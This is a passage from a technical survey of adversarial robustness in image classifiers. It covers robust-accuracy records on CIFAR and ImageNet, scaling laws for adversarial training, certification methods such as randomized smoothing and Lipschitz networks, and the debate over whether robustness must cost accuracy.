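Combining two networks gives a better balance between clean and robust accuracy. *MixedNUTS* (2024) mixes the outputs of an accurate ordinary network with those of a robust one. On CIFAR-100 it has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy, nearly 8 points better than the record holder on clean images and less than 1 point worse under attack. *MixedNUTS* measured robust accuracy with its own adaptive version of AutoAttack. The figure would be more convincing if it held up under an independent attack, given what happened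 to other defences that added a component to a robust network.

### ImageNet

Croce and colleagues publish a downloadable catalogue of robust networks. For ImageNet at 4/255, its best network from 2019 has a robust accuracy of 29.22%, its best from 2020 has 38.14%, and by 2022 the top score was 47.60%. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) reached 57.70% in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They started from networks already trained to classify unaltered images and replaced the first layer with a small stack of convolutions. Two other groups trained Swin-L, a network with 197 million weights, to 59.56% and 59.68%, the latter being the highest score in the catalogue.

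The difference between those two Swin-L scores means very little. RobustBench tests ImageNet networks on 5,000 images, so the 0.12-point gap is six images. For a random sample of that size, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

Smaller samples are less reliable still. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list AutoAttack scores on 1,000 random ImageNet images for four networks, two of which they took from RobustBench:

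| Network | 1,000 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 59.56% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 58.48% |

Both networks also score about 0.8 points higher on the clean versions of the smaller sample, so its images are probably a little easier. Swin-L's 62.3% would look like a new record beside the catalogue's figures only because it was measured on different images.

### Training on a billion images

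Wang, Li and colleagues' score of 71.0%, also measured on 5,000 images, is 11.4 points higher than the best earlier result they compare it with. Their network, which is not in the catalogue, is a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them together. It has about a billion weights, five times as many as Swin-L.

Ordinary adversarial training at that scale would have taken too much computation, so the researchers split it into three stages. In pre-training, the longest stage, the network saw 5.12 billion images, shrunk to 84 pixels a side and attacked with only one or two steps of PGD. It then trained on 38.4 million images at the usual 224 pixels with stronger attacks, and finally on 6.4 million at 336 pixels. This took about 12 times as much computation as the previous record. Using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have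 taken about 250 times as much.

In tests on a smaller transformer, shrinking the pre-training images to 112 pixels cut computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the training stage on full-size images, accuracy was only 39.3%.

Wang, Li and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes on different collections of images. These scores are for PGD with 20 steps, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack:

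| Network | Source of images (besides ImageNet) | Images seen in pre-training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 256 million | 52.5% |
| Large | – | 256 million | 54.7% |
| Huge | – | 256 million | 54.9% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 56.1% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 58.3% |
| Huge | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 60.5% |
| Large | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
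| Huge | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so the networks in the first three rows saw each image some 200 times. With those images, the huge network scored only 0.2 points higher than the large one. With ImageNet-21K, which has about 13 million images, it scored 2.2 points higher. As on CIFAR-10, a bigger network needs more images to be of much use. The large network also gained 1.4 points from ImageNet-21K while seeing no more images in total, so variety helps by itself. The last row changes the network, the images and the length of training together, so their separate contributions to the 68.2% can't be determined.

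The classifier in the last row used roughly 80 times as much computation as the one in the first row and scored 15.7 points higher. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign that the gains had stopped.

Part of the record may come from testing at a higher resolution. The robust accuracy of Singh, Croce and Hein's network rose from 57.7% to 59.4% when it was tested on images of 320 pixels a side instead of 224. This is a little surprising, because the attacker then has twice as many pixel values to change. Still, the gain of 1.7 points is small compared with the 11 points between the new record and the old one.

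### What CLIP contributes

The billion images in DataComp-1B come from the web and have captions instead of class labels. To train on them, Wang, Li and colleagues borrowed an idea from CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers called a vector. Training makes the vector of a picture similar to the vector of its caption and different from the vectors of other captions.

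The adversarial version uses an already trained text encoder with fixed weights. The attack changes a picture so that its vector matches the caption less well, and the image encoder learns to keep the two matched. The text encoder seems to matter little, as three sizes of it gave accuracies between 62.2% and 62.3%.

CLIP can also do zero-shot classification, which means classifying pictures without having seen labelled examples of the classes. It compares the picture's vector with the vectors of the written class names and picks the closest. The network that scored 71.0% also trained on ImageNet's own images, so its score is not zero-shot. The result shows that captioned web images are useful for adversarial training, but not how robust a zero-shot classifier would be.

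### A scaling law for robustness

If more images and larger networks keep raising the scores, perhaps the CIFAR-10 problem only needs more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by fitting a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of a training run. They varied

- the number of weights in the network, N, from 6 million to 316 million;
- the number of generated training images, D, from 5 million to 100 million, nearly all used only once;
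- the quality of the images, by using seven different generator settings.

They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower scores are better, and perfect imitations would score 0. Their image sets scored between 1.65 and 35.54. The rest of the setup hardly changed, and all the networks were WideResNets trained with ten-step PGD and the TRADES loss.

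The main formula is

L = A/Nᵃ + B′/Dᵇ + E′

where L is the TRADES loss on test images attacked with 40 steps of PGD. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. E′ is a floor that remains however large both become. Image quality affects the second term and the floor:

B′ = B(1 + FID)ᵏ and E′ = E(1 + FID)ᵐ

With perfect images, the brackets equal 1 and the formula reduces to A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted A, B, E, a and b to 40 runs on their best images. They then held those values fixed and fitted k and m to runs on three other sets of images. The floor was 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect images.

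The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and number of images. A training run takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. The multiplier is usually 6 for language models, but it is much larger here because a convolutional network applies each weight at many places in the image and because the attacks require extra computation. Minimising L for a given total shows that, with perfect images, ten times as much computation should go into a network about 3.0 times larger and 3.3 times as many images. With the worst images, a simpler fit suggests a network over five times larger and less than twice as many images.

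This advice implied that Wang, Pang and colleagues' record network was too large and had trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues followed it and, with the same amount of computation, trained a network less than a third of the size that reached 71.59%, about a point higher. They then used more computation to train the current record holder on 500 million generated images, 300 million of them distinct. Another of their networks reached 71.7% without training on any real photographs.

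### The predicted ceiling

When Bartoldson and colleagues converted the formula's predicted losses into accuracies, robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, even with perfect images. In their own small study, people also classified about 90% of the attacked images correctly. For a classifier to reach that level would require about 10³⁰ operations, which they calculate would take 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time some 3,000 years.

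The smallest run behind the main fit used 6 million weights and 5 million images, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The largest used 316 million weights and 100 million images, or about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The fit therefore covers a thousandfold range of computation, and the estimate extrapolates beyond it by a further factor of four billion. The current record holder, at a little over 10²¹ operations, tests only the beginning of that extrapolation.

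Bartoldson and colleagues also tried two other formulas. One is a plain power law, fitted to the lowest loss reached at each level of computation, which has no floor. The other is more complex and was designed to cope with poor images. The three agree fairly well on how large a network to train, but not on what happens far beyond the data:

| Formula | Loss at 10²⁵ operations, FID 1.76 | Floor, FID 1.76 | Loss at 10²⁵ operations, FID 0 | Floor, FID 0 |
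|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | 0.50 | none | – | – |
| Main formula | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| More complex formula | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

For images with an FID of 1.76, the plain power law predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations. Under the other two formulas, the loss never falls that low, however much computation is used. The ceiling near 90% therefore depends on including a floor for the loss in the formula, and the training runs are too small to show whether one exists.

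The estimate of 10³⁰ is even less reliable. As the loss approaches its floor, each further reduction takes far more computation, so a small error in the estimated floor changes the answer greatly. With perfect images, the loss would eventually reach 0.50 under the main formula but never would under the more complex one.

Applying the main formula to perfect images, which would have an FID of 0, is also an extrapolation, because the best generator had an FID of 1.65. Quality enters the formula through 1 + FID, which shrinks by about the same factor when FID falls from 1.65 to 0 as when it falls from 6 to 1.65. The formula already fits badly at the other end of the range, for the images with an FID of 35.54.

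Converting a loss into an accuracy is also difficult. The recipe includes label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability of 0.91 instead of 1. A correct answer with a probability of 0.91 still has a cross-entropy of 0.09, so part of the floor may not come from mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues used a separate fitted curve for the conversion, which also has to be extrapolated to losses that no trained network has reached.

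Even if 10³⁰ were a million times too high, matching human performance would still take about a thousand times as much computation as the current record, so simply enlarging this recipe looks like a poor way to solve CIFAR-10. The calculation does not cover other recipes, and Bartoldson and colleagues look to better algorithms and architectures. They also say that other researchers should test the scaling behaviour on other datasets and kinds of network, such as vision transformers on ImageNet, a combination on which Wang, Li and colleagues were still gaining accuracy after five billion images.

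## What can be proved about a classifier's robustness?

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same label at every point of the ball around a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so a classifier's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

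A certifier is a program that searches for these proofs. A sound certifier never certifies an image that has an adversarial example in its ball. A complete one also finds an adversarial example if one exists, which is as hard as computing robust accuracy exactly. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), complete certifiers had by then worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 activations (neuron outputs). Most certifiers are therefore incomplete and sometimes fail to certify an image on which the classifier is robust.

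### Bound propagation

One way to get a proof is to track how far each value inside the network can move. Take a tiny network with two inputs, two neurons and one score, where a positive score means the correct class:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.1

Let the inputs be 0.6 and 0.4, which give a score of 0.5, and let the ℓ∞ budget be 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, so h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. Combining the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ gives a lower bound on the score of 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.1. Because this bound is below zero, the method, called interval bound propagation, gives no certificate.

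This worst case can't happen, because x₁ must be 0.5 for h₁ to be 0.8 and 0.7 for h₂ to be 0.4. The intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same inputs.

Linear bounds do certify this image. Neither x₁ + x₂ nor x₁ − x₂ can be negative in the box, so ReLU leaves both unchanged, and the score is (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 3x₂ − x₁ − 0.1. Its lowest value in the box is 3 × 0.3 − 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.1, which is positive, as the certificate requires.

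The bounds on a neuron's output are less exact when its sum can have either sign. If the sum ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, the certifier has to enclose ReLU's bent graph between straight lines. The upper line rises from 0 at a sum of −0.2 to 0.2 at a sum of 0.2, so at a sum of 0 it allows an output of 0.1 where the true output is 0. Later layers multiply this gap by their weights. Looser bounds also leave more neurons with an uncertain sign, and each of those adds another gap.

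Depth alone can make plain interval bounds far too loose. For example, a layer can turn a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, with added constants that keep every value positive so that ReLU has no effect. Two such layers in a row give back a and b, apart from the constants, so the true ranges return to their original width after every second layer. But each layer makes the computed intervals √2 times wider, so after 20 layers they are 1,024 times too wide.

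Researchers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this restricts what it can learn. According to Cohen and colleagues, the developers of one such method acknowledged that many of their networks' weights had shrunk to exactly zero. As of 2019, none of these layer-by-layer methods had worked on a network large enough for ImageNet. They have a natural advantage in ℓ∞, because the ℓ∞ ball is already a box of intervals.

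### Lipschitz networks

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. If a classifier's scores have a known constant L, a certificate needs only the scores for the unaltered image. In ℓ2, changing the input by δ moves the list of scores by at most L‖δ‖, and the gap between any two scores then changes by at most √2 times that. The label therefore can't change within a radius of

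R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) covers the same result for general ℓp norms. If L = 1 and the gap is 0.5, the ℓ2 radius is about 0.35.

A large gap guarantees little robustness unless L is small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the gap around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. For an ordinary ResNet-56, the gap falls from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 around the same image, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.34.

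Every ordinary convolutional network has some finite L, but nobody knows its value. An easy upper bound is the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input, and for ReLU it is 1. This product is often far larger than L. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. For ten such pairs the product is over a million, which makes the certified radius over a million times smaller than the one the true constant would give.

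The usual remedy is to build layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it in any direction. Their product bound is then 1, however many layers there are. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint:

- A penalty in the training loss pulls the weights towards orthogonality. In practice they only come close, so the limit on L is no longer strict.
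- A formula converts unconstrained parameters into orthogonal weights. This is exact, but the training has to compute the formula at every step.
- The optimiser moves the weights only along the surface of orthogonal matrices.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, take the last route. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign, so they dropped learned convolutions. Their network shifts some channels by one position, mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices, and takes absolute values of some of them instead of using ReLU. They scaled this design to two billion weights.

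Attention, the core operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues describe modified versions that have one, but they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. This gap matters because the ImageNet network that performs best under attack is a transformer.

The limit on L must also hold everywhere. Khan and colleagues train a network to satisfy such a limit at randomly sampled points near the training images. This made their classifiers more robust to PGD, but an attacker may find an unsampled point where the limit fails, so they describe the robustness as empirical, not certified.

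### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any base classifier f into a new classifier g without analysing f's internals. To label an image x, g uses f to classify many copies of x, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and returns the most common label.

If f gives the top label with probability at least p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B, Cohen and colleagues prove that g keeps its label within an ℓ2 radius of

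R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Suppose σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, so p_B is at most 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

The reason is easiest to see with two classes. An attacker who moves x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The proof assumes nothing about f except its vote shares, so it has to allow for the worst f that would produce them. That turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. The move brings the centre of the cloud closer to this boundary by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations, and the probability of the top label falls to

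Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, the centre starts 2.326 standard deviations from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, that distance is 1.163, so moving the centre that far towards the boundary ties the vote.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about f. For any δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares around x but a different winning class at x + δ.

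Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above ½, use 1 minus the bound as p_B and return the candidate with its radius, which simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, abstain.

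In the example, the candidate needs roughly 99,100 of the 100,000 votes for the lower bound to reach 0.99. Sampling also limits the radius. Even a unanimous vote can support a radius of at most 1.5σ with 100 copies, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000. A modest increase in radius can therefore take ten times as much computation.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a graphics card of the time. Predicting a label without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, although the classifier then abstained on 12% of the images.

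Randomized smoothing was the first approach to produce certificates on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues chose a separate noise level σ for each radius and certified 49% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Clean accuracy fell from 67% to 57% to 44%, because larger radii need more noise, which hides what is in the picture.

Smoothing is in a sense another way to build a Lipschitz classifier. Brau and colleagues point out that applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a class gives a 1/σ-Lipschitz function of the image for every f. The noise limits the Lipschitz constant, as orthogonal layers do in LipNeXt.

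### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

Changing all d values of an image by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius R/√d. For the example radius of 1.16, the ℓ∞ radius is about 5.4/255 on CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, but only about 0.8/255 on ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels, where d is 150,528.

To cover the usual ℓ∞ budgets, an ℓ2 certificate must have a radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on ImageNet. With σ = 1 and 10,000 noisy copies of the image, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 3.2, so no ImageNet image could be certified at 4/255 this way without much more noise.

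For p greater than 2, replacing Gaussian noise with another distribution doesn't remove randomized smoothing's dependence on d, the number of input values. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) covers every noise distribution that guarantees robustness within an ℓp radius ε for all base classifiers. It shows that, for a given gap between the top two classes, the variance of the noise must grow at least in proportion to d^(1−2/p) · ε² in 99% of the pixels. For ℓ∞ this is dε². An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same ε needs noise with about seven times the standard deviation. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) also found that Gaussian noise has essentially the best possible dependence on d, even for p above 2.

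How much this matters depends on the images. Cohen and colleagues observed that larger pictures stay recognisable under more noise. The most favourable case is a CIFAR-10 image enlarged by turning each pixel into a 7-by-7 block. Averaging each block recovers the original and divides the noise by seven, so the classifier can tolerate seven times the σ. The ℓ2 radius and √d both grow sevenfold, so the ℓ∞ radius, which is the first divided by the second, is unchanged. Real ImageNet classes, such as similar breeds of dog, often differ in fine detail that heavy noise wipes out. Blum and colleagues therefore seem right to claim only that smoothing "might" be unable to certify ℓ∞ robustness for high-dimensional images.

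Some methods try to get around the limit. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, argue that smoothing's largest possible ℓ2 radius itself shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. They split an image into two smaller ones with m and n values and smooth each separately, which changes the rate to 1/√m + 1/√n. For two equal halves this is 2.8 times as large, but it still falls as images grow. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes a more ambitious scheme that also samples votes under a second noise distribution, which provides information that the plain formula lacks. The scheme's inventors prove that it can certify ℓ2 radii of order √d. The equivalent ℓ∞ radius would then not shrink as images grow.

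### Denoise, then classify

Smoothing works only if f can recognise very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead put a pretrained diffusion model in front of a pretrained classifier, without further training. A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise, which is what smoothing adds, so they only had to pick the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ.

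They also ran the denoiser once per copy instead of hundreds of times, which took less computation and made the classifier more accurate. They argue that the full process is less accurate because it adds fresh noise at each step, which can only destroy information about the original picture.

Purifiers built on much the same idea had failed badly against adaptive attacks. This one is safe from them within the certified radius because the theorem holds for any f, including the denoiser and classifier combined.

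On ImageNet, the new method certified 71.1% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier methods. Its clean accuracy was 82.8%. At a radius of 1.0, it certified 54.3%, about ten points more than before. At a radius of 3.0, however, it certified 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for an earlier method.

Part of the gain comes from a stronger classifier and more training data, which most earlier methods lacked. On CIFAR-10, one earlier method used extra data and certified 63.4% at a radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues certified 63.0%, or 65.5% after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images.

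In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors. The denoiser's estimate of the noise is slightly off, so its output differs from a clean photograph. They used a PGD-like search to find noise that makes the denoised image as hard as possible to classify, then fine-tuned the classifier on the resulting images.

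### The best certified accuracies

The LipNeXt and Hedayatnia results are among the highest reported in 2025 and 2026, and both groups claim the state of the art for their kind of certificate. All of them are for ℓ2, with the equivalent ℓ∞ radius alongside:

| Test set | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ equivalent | Source | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Network passes per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
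| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 0.6/255 | Hu and colleagues | 81.7% | 92.7% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 1.9/255 | Hu and colleagues | 55.8% | 92.7% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 62.8% | 75.2% | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 4.6/255 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 46.6% | 75.2% | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 0.6/255 | Hu and colleagues | 55.2% | 63.6% | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.42 | 1.9/255 | Hu and colleagues | 28.3% | 63.6% | 1 |
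| ImageNet | 0.14 | 0.09/255 | Hu and colleagues | 41.2% | 57.0% | 1 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.7/255 | Hu and colleagues | 22.4% | 41.0% | 1 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.3/255 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 79% | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.7/255 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 64% | 79% | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 2.0/255 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 29% | 68% | 10,000 |

Smoothing is far ahead of LipNeXt on ImageNet. It certifies nearly three times as many images at a radius of 1.0 and correctly classifies almost twice as many clean photographs. The two are closer on CIFAR-10, where Carlini and colleagues used smoothing to certify 65.5% of images at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the easier radius of 0.42. At the smallest radii, LipNeXt may well be level or better.

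Smoothing takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model handled 825 noisy copies a second on an A100 graphics processor, so the 100,000 copies for one certificate took about two minutes. Their ImageNet model needed 1.5 seconds per noisy copy, so 10,000 copies would take about four hours. LipNeXt needs one pass through one network, and its certificates have no sampling error because they don't rely on sampling.

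Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their 74% has a standard error of about 4.4 points and isn't clearly better than the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images. The 29% at a radius of 3.0 is a more convincing improvement on 13.1%. For CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues used 500 images and a small base classifier to match earlier work, which probably explains why the 2022 method still scores higher at a radius of 0.5.

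Much of LipNeXt's gain comes from its size. When trained without generated images, the version with 64 million weights certified 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.14, compared with 70.6% for the best earlier network, which had 68 million. The version with 256 million weights certified 73.2%. A still larger network, also trained on generated images, reached the 81.7% in the table. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that doubling the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

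For ℓ∞, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes guarantees converted from ℓ2 smoothing as state of the art. The conversion is conservative because the ℓ∞ ball touches the surface of the ℓ2 ball only at its corners, so a method that works on the ℓ∞ ball directly could in principle certify more. The largest converted radius in the table is 4.6/255 on CIFAR-10, with 46.6% certified accuracy, while the best network under attack keeps 73.71% accuracy at 8/255. In ℓ2 at a radius of 0.5, the best accuracies are 65.5% certified and 84.97% under attack. The certified and attacked results come from different networks, so the gap doesn't show how much is due to loose proofs and how much to accuracy lost in making classifiers provable.

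### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate proves that a label is stable, but the label may be wrong. If a network confidently labels a frog as a truck, a certificate can prove that it labels every nearby image as a truck too. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because the test images come with true labels. Photographs classified after deployment have no true labels, so a user can't tell from a certificate whether the network's answer is correct.

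The proof also covers only one ball around one image. A user can certify each new image as it comes in and reject those that fail, which Mangal and colleagues count as a separate use of certification. This still guarantees nothing about images outside the ball around each certified image.

The smoothing theorem applies to g, which returns the winner of an infinitely long vote, but a real system counts a finite number of copies. The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately, so on average up to ten certificates could be false in a test set of 10,000 images. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change the winner of the infinite vote but can make the vote so close that the real system will often abstain. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

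A certificate can also be wrong because of the software that computes it. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Many Lipschitz certifiers also use the power method to estimate how much a layer can stretch its input, and this estimate approaches the true value from below. If it stops at 0.9 when the true value is 1, every radius comes out 11% too large. Brau and colleagues also raise this concern about LipNeXt, whose Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline because it trains at low numerical precision. They report that a formal check of GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz certifier, found exploitable errors in its reference code. In one demonstration the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although there were adversarial examples within that distance.

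## Why is robustness hard to reach, and must it cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by about eight percentage points. Such losses may be unavoidable if the most accurate classifier for a set of images is never robust. They may also come from too few training images or from the way networks learn, in which case better data or methods could remove them.

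### A case where the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a simple problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

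A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all of them is reliable. With d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d ≈ 0.054, the average lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.108, can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, and the sign of the average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.108 can't flip its sign.

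If p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. To exceed 95%, it has to follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. Without an attacker, a disagreement nearly always means that the strong feature is wrong, which happens for 5% of inputs. But an attacker can create the same disagreement in the other 95% by reversing the weak features, and the classifier can't distinguish the two cases.

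A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes mistakes on only 1% of inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the natural disagreements. It then follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of the disagreements that the attacker creates, and its robust accuracy is at most 0.2 × 95% = 19%. In general, a clean accuracy of 1 − δ limits robust accuracy to

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy. More training data can't help, because the limit applies even to a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

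Tsipras and colleagues also found signs of this conflict in real images. When they trained on a small part of MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, but as they used more images the benefit shrank and then became a loss. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones took smaller changes to fool. According to its fitted curve, the ℓ∞ change needed to fool a network with 80% accuracy is about a third as large as for one with 60%.

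### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real images don't force this trade-off. They call a distribution r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such a distribution, they prove that a classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to r if it gives each input the label of the class that contains the nearest possible image. A frog image, for example, is at least 2r from every other class, so after any change smaller than r it is still less than r from the frog class and more than r from the others.

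They then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes in four datasets:

| Dataset | Budget ε | Needed (2ε) | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The last dataset, Restricted ImageNet, contains a subset of the ImageNet classes. Apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images, all four datasets pass easily. MNIST would pass even at the larger budget of 0.3, and Restricted ImageNet would pass even at 4/255.

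However, the theorem is about all possible images of each class, but the measurements cover only those in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but the gap matters more than they suggest. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with 3,072 weak features, the closest pair with different labels will be about 3.8 apart. That is more than 15 times the distance needed, because with so many features at least one nearly always differs a lot. The sample passes the test even though no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust on that distribution.

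Yang and colleagues also object that the bound of Tsipras and colleagues holds only for budgets of at least twice the shift in the means, whereas real budgets are far smaller than the separation between images. But the shift and the separation are different quantities. In the sample just described, the shift in the means is 0.054 and half the separation is about 1.9, so a budget can be more than twice the shift and still far smaller than the separation.

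Their training experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy after adversarial training was about 50 percentage points higher on the training images than on the test images. So they added dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With TRADES on SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. No change in training could have raised both if the data had already been forcing a trade-off on these networks.

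The best networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have also regained most of the lost clean accuracy while becoming more robust, so the early loss came mainly from the methods and training data of the time. Any one training method still trades accuracy against robustness, as the β setting in TRADES shows, and the data may mean that even the best classifier has to lose a little accuracy to be robust.

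A simpler argument against a forced trade-off is that people seem to be both accurate and robust, provided they still see the original class in every picture in the ball. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore.

### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such patterns in photographs. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still correlates after an attacker has changed the image within the budget. Useful features that are not robustly useful are called non-robust features.

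Their main experiment tests whether a network can learn from these features alone:

1. Take a training image, such as a frog, and choose a class for it, such as truck.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network label the image as a truck.
3. Put the altered image, which still looks like a frog, into a new training set with the label "truck".
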